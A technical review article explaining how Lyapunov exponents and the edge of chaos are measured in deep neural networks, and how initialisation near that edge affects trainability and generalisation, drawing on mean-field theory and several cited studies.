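One way to estimate the exponent is to take the logarithm of the geometric mean of the Jacobian norms from T passes. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, divided by √N. It equals the root mean square of the singular values, so it measures how far the network stretches a small change to the input in a random direction. Feng and colleagues ran 100 images through 500 passes each. They averaged over the images at the final pass instead of over the passes, because they assumed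 that almost every image ends up in the same long-run behaviour. Their theory places the edge of chaos where this norm equals one.

This method needs one Jacobian per image and no long products of matrices, but it treats the Jacobians of successive passes as unrelated random matrices. Suppose N = 2 and every pass doubles nudges in one direction and halves them in the other. The Jacobian norm is 1.46, so the estimated exponent is 0.38. The true exponent is ln 2, or 0.69, if nudges in the same direction double every time, but it is 0 if the two directions swap roles at every pass, because each nudge then doubles and halves in turn.

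The error can be larger in trained networks, whose Jacobians often have a few large singular values and many small ones. Take a Jacobian with N = 784 that stretches one direction 10 times and flattens all the others. Its norm is 10/28, or 0.36, so the estimated exponent is −1.03, which suggests an ordered network. If the stretched direction keeps mapping onto itself, the true exponent is +2.30. Feng and colleagues found a small discrepancy of this general kind in DenseNet, a deep image classifier. The norm estimate put the network slightly on the stable side, which didn't quite match direct plots of its long-run behaviour. They suggested that correlations among the weights caused the mismatch.

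**The leading eigenvalue of a product of Jacobians.** The researcher runs the network until it settles down, then multiplies the Jacobians of the next τ passes. The exponent is the logarithm of the largest absolute value among the product's eigenvalues, divided by τ. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector that it doesn't turn. This method keeps the relations between successive Jacobians, which the geometric mean discards.

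This method is also the most fragile numerically. Feng and colleagues used one image and 200 passes, discarding the first 100, because their eigenvalue routine often failed to converge on longer runs. In long products of Jacobians, many entries became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. In one of their two comparisons, the method gave no usable result for some networks. The usual fix is to multiply a single perturbation vector by one Jacobian at a time, record how much it grows, and rescale it to its original length before the next pass.

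Eigenvalues can also miss temporary growth. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, so its estimated exponent is −0.69. Yet it stretches a nudge along the second axis about 10 times on the first pass, and the nudge doesn't shrink below its original size until the eighth. Random layers behave similarly. According to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), the eigenvalues and singular values of products of random Gaussian matrices behave very differently because the eigenvectors are far from orthogonal. This matters little over hundreds of passes, but it makes eigenvalues a poor guide to a single pass.

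One method tracks the distance between two trajectories. The researcher passes an input and a slightly altered copy through the network T times and computes (1/T) ln(|δx_T| / |δx₀|), where |δx₀| and |δx_T| are the distances between the two at the start and after T passes. The method needs only two runs of the network and no Jacobian. Feng and colleagues used it for their largest models, the deep image classifiers DenseNet and ResNet.

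The distance between two chaotic trajectories stops growing when it is about as large as the region in which the states move. Suppose this region has a size of about 1, the initial distance is 10⁻⁸ and the true exponent is 0.5. The distance reaches its maximum after about 37 passes. If it is measured after 500 passes, the formula gives ln(10⁸)/500, or about 0.037. The result would be the same for a network with a true exponent of 2. In an ordered network, the distance shrinks to the size of the computer's rounding error, and the two trajectories may become identical.

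After a long run, the final distance shows whether a network is ordered or chaotic, but not how strongly. Feng and colleagues often plotted the distance itself for this purpose. Measuring a rate requires stopping while the distance is still growing exponentially. Danovski and colleagues did this for weights by looking for the stretch of training that best fits an exponential curve.

In a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the three methods gave similar patterns as the networks moved from order to chaos, apart from the gaps in the eigenvalue results. This is reasonable evidence that the methods find the same boundary in those networks, but weaker evidence that they agree on the size of the exponent away from it.

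### Is a zero exponent the same as a Lipschitz constant of one?

Molinaro and colleagues define the exponent by the separation of two trajectories. They take the ratio of the final distance between the trajectories to the initial distance to be approximately the Lipschitz constant, and conclude that the exponent is about zero when the constant is about one. Even if the ratio were the Lipschitz constant, an exponent near zero would allow a constant far from one. For example, an exponent of 0.05 over 100 layers gives a constant of e⁵, or about 148.

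The ratio also covers only one nudge, whereas the Lipschitz constant covers the worst case. A linear network, which has no activation functions, illustrates the difference. Its Jacobian is the same for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is the Jacobian's largest singular value.

Suppose that the layers are infinitely wide and the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/N, where N is the width. This is the edge of chaos for a linear network. The mean squared singular value is exactly 1 at any depth, so a nudge in a typical direction keeps its length. Pennington and colleagues give the largest squared singular value after L layers as

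(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L

which is 4 for one layer and about 28.5 for ten. The strongest stretch is the square root of this number.

| Layers | Typical stretch | Strongest stretch | Finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 16.5 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 52 | 0.004 |

As the network gets deeper, the finite-time exponent approaches zero, but the Lipschitz constant moves further from one and is roughly √(eL) for large depth L. If a ten-layer linear network of this kind is exactly at the edge of chaos, a researcher who perturbed its input in a random direction would report an exponent of 0, and one who calculated the largest singular value would report 0.17. Both would be right. If the largest singular value gave an exponent of zero instead, the network would be in the ordered phase.

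The effect persists with activation functions. For a random ReLU network at the edge, Pennington and colleagues find that the largest squared singular value is about 2eL at large depth L, so the strongest stretch over 100 layers is a factor of about 23. Gaussian weights aren't essential either. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for wide layers and fixed depth, a broad class of random weights gives a Jacobian of the same size as critical Gaussian weights do.

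The two conditions coincide in the special case of a linear network whose weight matrices are all orthogonal. Such matrices only rotate or reflect their input, so every singular value of their product is 1 at any depth. The exponent is therefore zero and the Lipschitz constant is one.

If any network's Lipschitz constant is at most one, the network can't stretch a small change to any input, so none of its finite-time exponents can be positive. An exponent of zero for some inputs or directions doesn't imply that the Lipschitz constant is at most one, because the exponents for other inputs or directions can still be positive.

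Molinaro and colleagues' theorems hold despite this problem, because they only assume that a trained network's Lipschitz constant stays below some fixed limit, which could be 148 or 10,000. But the problem affects one of the researchers' reasons for expecting such a limit, particularly a limit of about one.

### Rescaling a network without changing its answers

A classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Multiplying all the weights and thresholds of its last layer by 10 makes every logit 10 times larger, so its predictions, and therefore its accuracy on any dataset, stay the same. The Jacobian up to the logits and the Lipschitz constant also become 10 times larger, which raises the finite-time exponent by ln(10)/L. In a ten-layer network, this increase is 0.23, which is enough to move an exponent from −0.10 (ordered) to +0.13 (chaotic).

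The test loss does change, because larger logits mean more confident probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the logit of the wrong one is higher by 1. The cross-entropy loss on this example is about 1.3. After the rescaling, the difference is 10 and the loss is about 10. A rising exponent can therefore accompany a rising test loss only because the network has become more confident in the same answers. Training tends to increase the logits, because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can reduce its training loss further just by making them larger.

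The measurements by Feng and colleagues stop at the last hidden layer, so changes to the output weights don't affect them. However, their networks use ReLU, and multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. One can therefore multiply all the weights and thresholds leading into the last hidden layer by 10 and divide the output weights by 10. This leaves the logits, predictions, probabilities and test loss unchanged, but makes the Jacobian norm from a picture to the hidden layer 10 times larger. It also changes the results of repeated passes, because each pass now returns a state 10 times larger for the same input.

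Two networks that compute the same function can therefore lie on opposite sides of the edge as Feng and colleagues measure it. In practice, the starting weights and training settings influence which of the many possible scales gradient descent reaches. A Jacobian norm of one at the epoch with the lowest test loss thus reflects the training run as well as the function it found.

A network that forecasts a fluid's velocity has less of this freedom, because multiplying its output by 10 would make its forecasts wrong. The data fix the scale of both the input and the output, so the exponent is better defined for such a network than for the image classifiers that Molinaro and colleagues use as evidence.

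## Why do very deep networks need to start near the edge of chaos?

A network begins training with random weights, and a very deep network can fail to learn anything if their spread is poorly chosen. Two overlapping groups of researchers worked out why in 2016. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues calculated how inputs travel through a random layered network in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues used that calculation in *Deep Information Propagation* to predict how deep a network can be and still train. Both groups used mean-field theory, which is exact for random networks with infinitely wide layers and which physicists had already applied to recurrent networks.

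### The size of one input

In a network with N neurons in every layer, each neuron adds its bias to the weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. The bias is the threshold from earlier with its sign flipped. The total z then goes through the activation function g. The weights start as random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases as random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_b². The theory has only two settings, σ_w² and σ_b².

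Each total z is a sum of many independent random terms, so across a wide layer the totals follow a bell curve centred on zero. A single number then describes the size of the signal in that layer: the variance q of the totals. The next layer's variance is

q′ = σ_w² · E[g(√q ζ)²] + σ_b²

where ζ is a random number from the standard bell curve and E is the average over it. This is the variance map. Applying it again and again brings q to a fixed point q\*, a value that the map leaves unchanged.

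For example, in a tanh network with a weight variance of 1.95 and a bias variance of 0.09, an input's variance q grows from 0.1 to 0.25 after one layer, then to 0.43, 0.58, 0.67 and 0.72, approaching a fixed point of about 0.77. Inputs that start above the fixed point shrink towards it. Poole and colleagues found that q often settles within four layers, so a deep tanh network soon loses information about the size of its input.

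### The difference between two inputs

Now send two almost identical inputs through the same network, and let δⱼ be the small difference between their totals at neuron j. The neuron's outputs differ by g′(zⱼ)δⱼ, where g′ is the slope of the activation function. Every neuron in the next layer adds up these differences with its own random weights. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms average out and only the squares remain. The biases cancel because both inputs meet the same ones. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between the inputs by the growth factor

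χ₁ = σ_w² · E[g′(√q\* ζ)²]

Because χ₁ multiplies the squared distance, the Lyapunov exponent per layer is ½ ln χ₁. The network is ordered if χ₁ < 1, chaotic if χ₁ > 1, and at the edge of chaos if χ₁ = 1.

For tanh networks, the edge of chaos is a curve in the plane of weight variance and bias variance. It starts at a weight variance of 1 with no bias, and the weight variance rises with the bias variance, reaching 1.95 at a bias variance of 0.09. Bias makes each neuron's total input larger, which pushes it towards the flat ends of the tanh function, so the weights have to be larger to make up for the smaller slopes.

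The growth factor only describes small differences. For inputs further apart, Poole and colleagues followed the correlation between the two sets of totals, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the ordered phase, the correlation of any two inputs goes to 1. In the chaotic phase, it goes to a lower value, which approaches 0 for large weights and doesn't depend on how similar the inputs were to begin with. A deep network in either phase therefore loses the information about which inputs resembled each other, so two photographs of the same cat end up as similar as a photograph of a cat and one of a truck.

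Poole and colleagues studied how complicated a function a random network can compute, and found that chaos helps. When they sent a circle of inputs through a chaotic network, the circle's image became more tangled with every layer, and its curvature grew exponentially with depth. They proved that a shallow network can't compute such functions efficiently. The argument for starting at the edge comes from training rather than from these results.

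### How deep a network can be

In the ordered phase the squared distance shrinks by the factor χ₁ per layer, so it falls to 1/e of its value over

ξ = −1/ln χ₁

layers. Schoenholz and colleagues call ξ a depth scale. In the chaotic phase the correlation also approaches its final value exponentially, over a depth scale that depends on the slope of the correlation map at that value. The depth scale becomes infinite at the edge, so a network initialised there can be arbitrarily deep, in theory, without exponential loss.

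"Deep Information Propagation" tested this on fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and weight variances between 1 and 4, trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks could be trained up to a depth of about six times the depth scale. The same limit held for both datasets, for short and long training, and for two training algorithms. Networks nearer the edge also trained faster.

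The table evaluates the formulas for a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.09. Its last column applies the six-scale limit.

| Weight variance | Growth factor χ₁ | Exponent per layer | Depth scale (layers) | Greatest trainable depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 2.8 | about 17 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | −0.06 | 8.4 | about 50 |
| 1.8 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 30 | about 180 |
| 1.95 | 1 | 0 | infinite | no limit |

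A ten-layer network trains at any of these settings. On the ordered side, the limit of six depth scales corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of −3 divided by the number of layers, so the exponent can be as low as −0.3 for ten layers but only −0.03 for a hundred. At this limit, the distance between two inputs has shrunk to about 1/20 of its original value. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the limit of six.

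### Why gradients follow the same factor

Training uses backpropagation, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it multiplies the error signal by the transpose of the weight matrix that the input passed through, and by the same slopes g′. Random weights stretch a signal by the same average amount in both directions, so each layer also multiplies the squared size of the gradient by χ₁.

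The factors compound across layers, as they do for differences between inputs. In a 100-layer network with a growth factor of 0.9, the gradient in the bottom layers is about 1/200 of its size at the top, so those layers hardly learn. With a growth factor of 1.1, the gradient is about 120 times larger at the bottom, so a step size that suits the top layers is far too large for the bottom ones. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks of 240 layers and saw the predicted exponential shrinking and growth over many orders of magnitude. Their derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights, but the measured rates agreed well with it.

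Stable gradients aren't enough to make a very deep network trainable, as dropout shows. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons each time an input passes through the network. Two copies of the same photograph then pass through different sets of neurons, so their activations can't stay perfectly correlated, and the sharp boundary between order and chaos disappears. The gradients can still keep a stable size, but switching off just 1 per cent of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. The depth scale of the correlation predicted this limit well, and *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later refined the prediction.

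### ReLU, skip connections and normalisation

ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so it keeps half of the squared signal on average, and its squared slope is also one half on average. The variance map becomes q′ = σ_w²q/2 + σ_b², and the growth factor is σ_w²/2. The growth factor is 1 at the edge, so the weight variance must be 2, but q then grows by σ_b² in every layer unless the bias variance is zero. ReLU's edge is therefore a single point, with a weight variance of 2 and no bias, as Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019). This is also the popular starting rule that He and colleagues proposed in 2015 to keep the size of the signal constant.

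Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons for 100 epochs. Those that started at the edge of chaos scored 93.6 per cent on MNIST's test digits with ReLU and 97.2 per cent with tanh. Those that started in the ordered phase scored about 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

Most modern deep networks don't need exact tuning because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Hayou and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with simple skip connections and no bias preserves correlations about as well as a plain ReLU network at the edge, whatever its weight variance. Small differences between inputs still grow, but the signal grows at the same rate. With a weight variance of 1, each layer multiplies the squared size of both by 1.5. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore +0.20 per layer, which looks chaotic even though the inputs stay about as distinguishable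 as in a plain network at the edge.

The growing signal is a separate problem, which normalisation layers deal with by rescaling the numbers in each layer to a standard size. In a ReLU network without biases, they also make the starting weight variance irrelevant to the output, because doubling a layer's weights doubles its numbers and normalisation undoes the doubling. Normalisation alone doesn't guarantee that a deep network will train. When Hayou and colleagues added it to their 200-layer tanh networks, which had no skip connections, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.2 to 10.7 per cent. They suggested that the first training step also changes the normalisation parameters, which upsets the balance at the edge of chaos.

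According to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), researchers have applied mean-field analysis to most common architectures, including convolutional, recurrent and residual networks. However, the strict form of the condition of starting near the edge of chaos applies to plain deep networks without skip connections or normalisation.

### Points on the edge are not equally good

At the edge, a network preserves tiny differences, but it still slowly makes inputs that are further apart more alike. Hayou and colleagues showed that for smooth activation functions such as tanh, the correlation between two inputs' signals approaches 1, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/(κℓ) after ℓ layers. The compression rate κ is larger where the steady signal is larger. For ReLU the gap shrinks faster, as 9π²/(2ℓ²). After 100 layers, the gap is about 0.043 for tanh at a bias variance of 0.09, where κ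 is 0.23, and about 0.004 for ReLU.

Choosing a point on the tanh curve is therefore a compromise. Near the zero-bias end, the signal is so small that tanh is almost a straight line, so the network preserves similarities but is almost linear. Further along, the network is more nonlinear, but it compresses its inputs faster and many neurons saturate, meaning their inputs fall on the flat ends of tanh. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) shows that networks at these points learn poorly within about 100 epochs, even though they are on the edge of chaos.

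The best starting point depends on the network's depth. Hayou and colleagues recommend choosing κ so that κ times the number of layers is about 1. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. It found that a network on the edge behaves like an ordered one when this product is too small and like a chaotic one when it is too large.

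### The edge moves in networks of finite width

The mean-field formulas replace an average over a layer's neurons with its expected value, but in a real layer, which has perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand neurons, the average fluctuates. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by a slightly random factor, so the logarithm of the distance follows a random walk through the layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated the walk's average step.

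If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, so the average squared distance over many networks stays the same at every layer. But a typical network has about as many of one factor as of the other, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so after 100 layers its squared distance has fallen to about 60 per cent of its initial value. The average doesn't fall because a few networks draw mostly 1.1s and end up with much larger distances.

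Caesar's formula for the average step in the logarithm of the squared distance is

ln χ₁ + a₁/N

where a₁ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the variances. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, a₁ is −1.68. A network of width 64 that starts exactly at the infinite-width edge therefore has an average step of −0.026, which shrinks the squared distance to about 1/14 over 100 layers. Such a network is in the ordered phase. For ReLU, a₁ is −2.5, which at width 100 gives a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.013, the same value as the formula of Haas and colleagues.

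To restore the balance, the weights must be slightly larger. Caesar calculated that the edge moves up by about 8/N in weight variance for tanh at this bias, which is 0.12 at width 64 and 0.008 at width 1,000. This shift is several times larger than a₁/N because larger weights also push more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh, so the growth factor responds only weakly to the weights. The simulated shift was 0.14 at width 64, and the formula matched simulations to within statistical error at widths of 256 and above. With no bias the edge moves further, from 1 to 1.31 at width 64. Gradients follow the same random walk, so a typical gradient also neither vanishes nor explodes at the corrected edge.

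The squared distance between nearby inputs, averaged over many networks, has a different critical point from the typical distance, because rare networks in which the distance grows a great deal dominate the average. At the infinite-width edge, the average grows with depth while the typical distance shrinks. Keeping the average constant therefore takes slightly smaller weights than the infinite-width theory gives, and keeping the typical distance constant takes slightly larger ones. The typical distance is the relevant one for training a single network.

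Caesar uses this difference to explain why simulations showed a shift of the edge that calculations did not. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) and Terin (2026) calculated corrections to averages over networks and found no shift at the order they considered. Tamai and colleagues measured the Lyapunov exponent of random tanh networks and found that, with narrow layers, it was negative at every weight variance they tried. The exponent rose with width and eventually crossed zero close to the predicted point. Caesar reports that D'Inverno and colleagues (2026) also saw finite-size effects when they mapped the boundary using one fixed set of random numbers. Simulations of this kind follow single networks, so they show typical behaviour.

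Tamai and colleagues also found that the gap between the correlation and 1, averaged over 10,000 networks, shrank faster than the infinite-width theory predicts. They fitted an extra decay rate proportional to 1/N but couldn't calculate it. Caesar points out that this rate describes an average over networks, so it isn't the same as a₁. The explanation seems convincing, since the calculated step agrees with simulations to within 1 or 2 per cent at widths of 64 and 256 over most of the edge. But for orthogonal weights the measured values are 13 to 18 per cent below the theory, and Caesar hasn't found out why.

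### Does the correction help in practice?

Caesar built the results into an initialisation rule called Crinit. It first picks a point on the edge to suit the network's depth. κ times the depth is about 2 there, which is close to Hayou and colleagues' rule. Crinit then moves the weights to the edge as corrected for the network's width, and scales the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size.

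The main test used tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons and no skip connections or normalisation. Caesar trained 100 networks for each rule on MNIST for two epochs.

| Starting rule | Position in the infinite-width theory | Mean test accuracy | Networks reaching 85% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | ordered phase | 0.114 | 0 |
| He | chaotic phase | 0.567 | 0 |
| LeCun | zero-bias end of the edge | 0.713 | 10 |
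| Infinite-width edge, point chosen for depth | on the edge | 0.893 | 88 |
| Crinit | slightly on the chaotic side | 0.903 | 91 |

The correction for width made no clear difference to accuracy. Crinit scored about 0.01 higher than the uncorrected edge, with a standard error of 0.012 on the difference. At this depth the correction changes the weight variance by only 0.07. In networks with 96 layers of 32 neurons, where the correction should matter more, Crinit scored 0.660 and the uncorrected edge 0.684. The only clear benefit was slightly faster training. With 32 layers of 64 neurons, Crinit reached 85 per cent training accuracy in 159 steps, compared with 164 for the uncorrected edge.

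Most of the improvement over LeCun's rule came from the choice of point and the scaling of the first layer. LeCun's rule, with a weight variance of 1 and no bias, is on the infinite-width edge, so the networks that scored 0.713 and 0.893 both started there. ReLU networks at their single critical point scored only 0.491. Starting at the edge is therefore not enough for a deep and narrow network. In networks of only 32 layers, LeCun's rule, the uncorrected edge and Crinit differed little, scoring 0.944, 0.951 and 0.952.

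### Trainability is not generalisation

These experiments report test accuracy, but they mostly measure whether a network trained at all. Only 10 of the 100 networks initialised with LeCun's rule ever reached 85 per cent accuracy on their training images. Their poor test scores reflect a failure to fit the data, so they don't show how well a network performs on new images once it has fitted its training images. The same is true of the 10 per cent scores of Hayou and colleagues' ordered networks.

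Schoenholz and colleagues stressed that they were studying trainability and had not tried to optimise test accuracy. Their trained networks fitted the training data perfectly and scored 98 per cent on test digits and 55 per cent on test photographs. Whether the starting phase affects test error among networks that train equally well is a separate question.

Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, built networks in which each neuron randomly receives one of two activation functions, tanh or Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU), and keeps it. The signal dies out with depth in a network dominated by tanh and grows in one dominated by Swish. In random networks of width 500, the Lyapunov exponent crossed zero when about 83 per cent of the neurons used Swish. The theory gives 91 per cent for very small inputs and a lower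 figure for inputs of ordinary size.

Lesser and Chowdhury then trained networks with different mixtures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Test loss and accuracy were best at an intermediate mixture, which was close to 83 per cent for MNIST but further from that value for Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that the transition at the start of training directly affects learning.

However, the trained networks had only two hidden layers, so a small difference between inputs had few layers in which to fade or grow. Lesser and Chowdhury themselves argue that shallow networks gain little from being tuned to the critical mixture. The advantage may come from having two kinds of neuron, whatever the exponent. Changing the mixture also changes the exponent, so a fairer test would keep the mixture fixed and move the exponent through zero by scaling the weights.

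## Does the starting phase affect generalisation?

Researchers have tested whether the starting phase affects generalisation, not just training, by calculating the predictions of extremely wide networks and by training small networks until they make no mistakes on the training set. Both approaches show that a strongly chaotic start makes a network generalise badly. An ordered start does much less harm, provided the network is shallow enough to train.

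### How a very wide network makes predictions

Adjusting a network's weights to improve its output for one input also changes its outputs for other inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures how much. To calculate it for two inputs, we take the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight at both inputs, multiply the two slopes, and add up the products over all weights. A large value means that training on one input strongly affects the output for the other, so the kernel measures how similar the two inputs are for that network.

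The kernel normally changes during training, because the weights do. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that it stays fixed in an infinitely wide network whose weights are suitably scaled. The starting variances then determine the kernel, and the kernel and the training examples determine the predictions. If such a network trains to the end with squared error as its loss, its prediction for a new input, averaged over random starts, is

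k · K⁻¹ · y

Here k lists the kernel values between the new input and each training example, K is the table of kernel values between the training examples, and y lists the correct outputs for the training examples.

Suppose there are only two training examples, A with the answer +1 and B with the answer −1. Scale the kernel so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. If A and B have similarity s, and the new input has similarity a to A and b to B, the prediction is

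(a − b) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.2, a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the prediction is 0.5, which puts the new input in A's class.

The kernel also determines how long training takes. Gradient descent learns the average of the two answers and the difference between them at speeds in the ratio 1 + s to 1 − s. The faster one limits the step size, so the number of steps needed grows with this ratio, called the condition number. In the example it is 1.5.

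### What depth does to the kernel

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how the kernel changes with network depth. The table applies their results to the two training examples, using similarities chosen for illustration.

| Network | A to B | New input to A | New input to B | Prediction | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
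| Shallow | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Deep, ordered | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 249 |
| Deep, chaotic | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.02 |

In the ordered phase, all inputs become almost equally similar. The remaining differences shrink exponentially with depth, but the prediction is a ratio of two such differences, so it does not shrink with them. Xiao and colleagues show that it approaches a limit that still depends on the data. The condition number grows without bound, and so does the training time. Their theory therefore implies that a deep ordered network generalises if it can be trained.

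In the chaotic phase, the kernel between an input and itself grows by the growth factor χ₁ at every layer, while the kernel between different inputs stays finite, so the ratio of the second to the first shrinks towards zero. Training on one example then hardly affects the network's output for any other. The network can therefore memorise each training example separately, but its output for a new input stays close to what the random starting weights produced. Xiao and colleagues compare such a network to a hash function, which turns similar inputs into unrelated codes.

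In the chaotic phase, the prediction shrinks with depth roughly as (χ_c/χ₁)^depth, where χ_c is the factor by which each layer multiplies the gap between the correlation of two inputs and its final value. By these formulas, the prediction of a tanh network without bias should fall to 1/e of its size over about seven layers at a weight variance of 2, and over about two layers at a weight variance of 4.

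These results seem to contradict Schoenholz and colleagues, who could not train very deep chaotic networks, but the learning rate probably explains the difference. In the chaotic phase, the largest usable learning rate is inversely proportional to the kernel, which grows about six-million-fold over 50 layers at a weight variance of 4. A chaotic network is trainable in Xiao and colleagues' sense if the learning rate can be made that small. In the ordered phase, the largest usable learning rate hardly depends on depth.

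At the edge of chaos, kernel values grow in proportion to depth. As the network gets deeper, the similarity between any two different inputs approaches one third, and the kernel's condition number approaches (m + 2)/2 for m training examples, or 501 for a thousand examples. Predictions shrink only in proportion to 1/depth. Xiao and colleagues use these results to explain why networks with thousands of layers can still generalise if they start at the edge of chaos.

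They tested the theory on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. They trained networks at 400 combinations of depth and weight variance on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and set each network's learning rate to a tenth of its theoretical maximum. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network classified its training photographs perfectly but scored about 10 per cent on new ones, the same as guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth but the networks generalised better. The theory's depth scales predicted where training began to fail in the ordered phase and where generalisation began to fail in the chaotic phase.

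This is the clearest evidence that the starting phase affects generalisation and not just training, since the chaotic networks had fitted their data completely. But the theory describes networks so wide that their kernel doesn't change during training. Xiao and colleagues point out that real networks often don't meet this condition, for instance because they are too narrow or the learning rate is large. The kernel of such a network can change as it learns, and the theory does not show whether this could make up for a poor starting phase.

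### Initial weights and the preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a string of seven 0s and 1s, so there are 128 possible inputs, and a target function assigns each one 0 or 1. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested the networks on the other 64.

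About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with the target on all 64 training inputs, and most of them do no better than chance on the rest. Mingard and colleagues argue that a network finds one that generalises because networks favour simple functions and most targets people care about are simple. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and checking how well the string compresses.

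The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* varies the strength of a network's preference for simple functions by changing the standard deviation of the starting weights between 1 and 8. A larger value pushes a tanh network into the chaotic phase. The biases have one tenth of the weights' standard deviation, and with that ratio the mean-field formulas put the edge of chaos at a weight standard deviation of about 1.2. A network at 1 is therefore slightly ordered, with a growth factor of about 0.88, and one at 8 is far into chaos.

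Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced, to see which functions a network tends to produce before training. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability of any one function roughly halved with each extra unit of complexity. The number of possible functions doubles with each unit, so the two effects cancel, and random networks were about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity.

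At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Complex functions dominated anyway, because the probability per function fell too slowly with complexity to offset the growing number of functions. A small shortfall is enough to cause this. If the number of functions doubles with each unit of complexity but the probability of each falls by a factor of only 2^0.9, then over 100 units complex functions as a group become about 1,000 times as likely as simple ones.

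The difference carried over to trained networks. On simple targets, the networks that started at 8 made far more test errors than those that started at 1. They typically settled on a function more complex than the target, and the slightly ordered networks on a simpler one. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also consider a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data, which did no better than chance on any target.

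Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has roughly one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied this probability by how often random weights produce functions of a given complexity, and the result matched the trained networks well. This suggests that most of the difference comes from the starting distribution and that gradient descent did little to correct it.

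Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They trained tanh networks with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, stopping when a network first classified all of its training images correctly. Test error rose with the spread of the starting weights and with depth, both of which push a network further into chaos. When they mislabelled a quarter or half of the digits to make the target more complex, networks with smaller starting weights had less of an advantage.

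### Is the exponent responsible?

In these experiments, chaos accompanies a weaker preference for simple functions, but the two can occur separately. Mingard and colleagues found that changing the starting weights of a ReLU network barely affects which functions it favours, even though larger weights raise its Lyapunov exponent.

Scaling up all the weights in a ReLU network without biases only rescales its outputs. Doubling every weight, for example, raises the Lyapunov exponent by ln 2 (about 0.69) per layer but leaves the predicted class unchanged. In a tanh network, larger weights also push neurons onto the flat parts of the tanh curve, which changes the shape of the function as well as its scale.

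A positive exponent at the start therefore suggests poor generalisation in tanh networks, but not in every network. Generalisation seems to depend on how a network's output changes relative to the output's overall size, or on whether neighbouring inputs receive the same class. The exponent captures this only when the signal keeps a steady size from layer to layer, as it does in tanh networks after the first few layers.

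### Choosing a point along the edge

Networks that start on the edge of chaos can still saturate, which slows learning. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva and colleagues looked for the point on the edge for tanh networks where a neuron's outputs are spread most evenly between −1 and 1, because they expected saturation to interfere with training beyond it. The spread is most even when the variance of the neuron's total input is π²/12, or about 0.82. On the edge, this happens at a weight variance of 2.00 and a bias variance of 0.104.

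Bukva and colleagues then trained 100-layer networks on MNIST from starting points all along the edge. Accuracy was flat over a broad range of weight variances and fell once the variance was too large. At a learning rate of about 0.001, the drop came at a weight variance of about 2.5, fairly close to the predicted 2.0. At lower learning rates, it came at much higher variances, up to about ten times the predicted value. They think the differences might disappear with unlimited training. The result therefore mainly concerns how quickly a network learns, and gives little reason to expect one point on the edge to generalise better than another.

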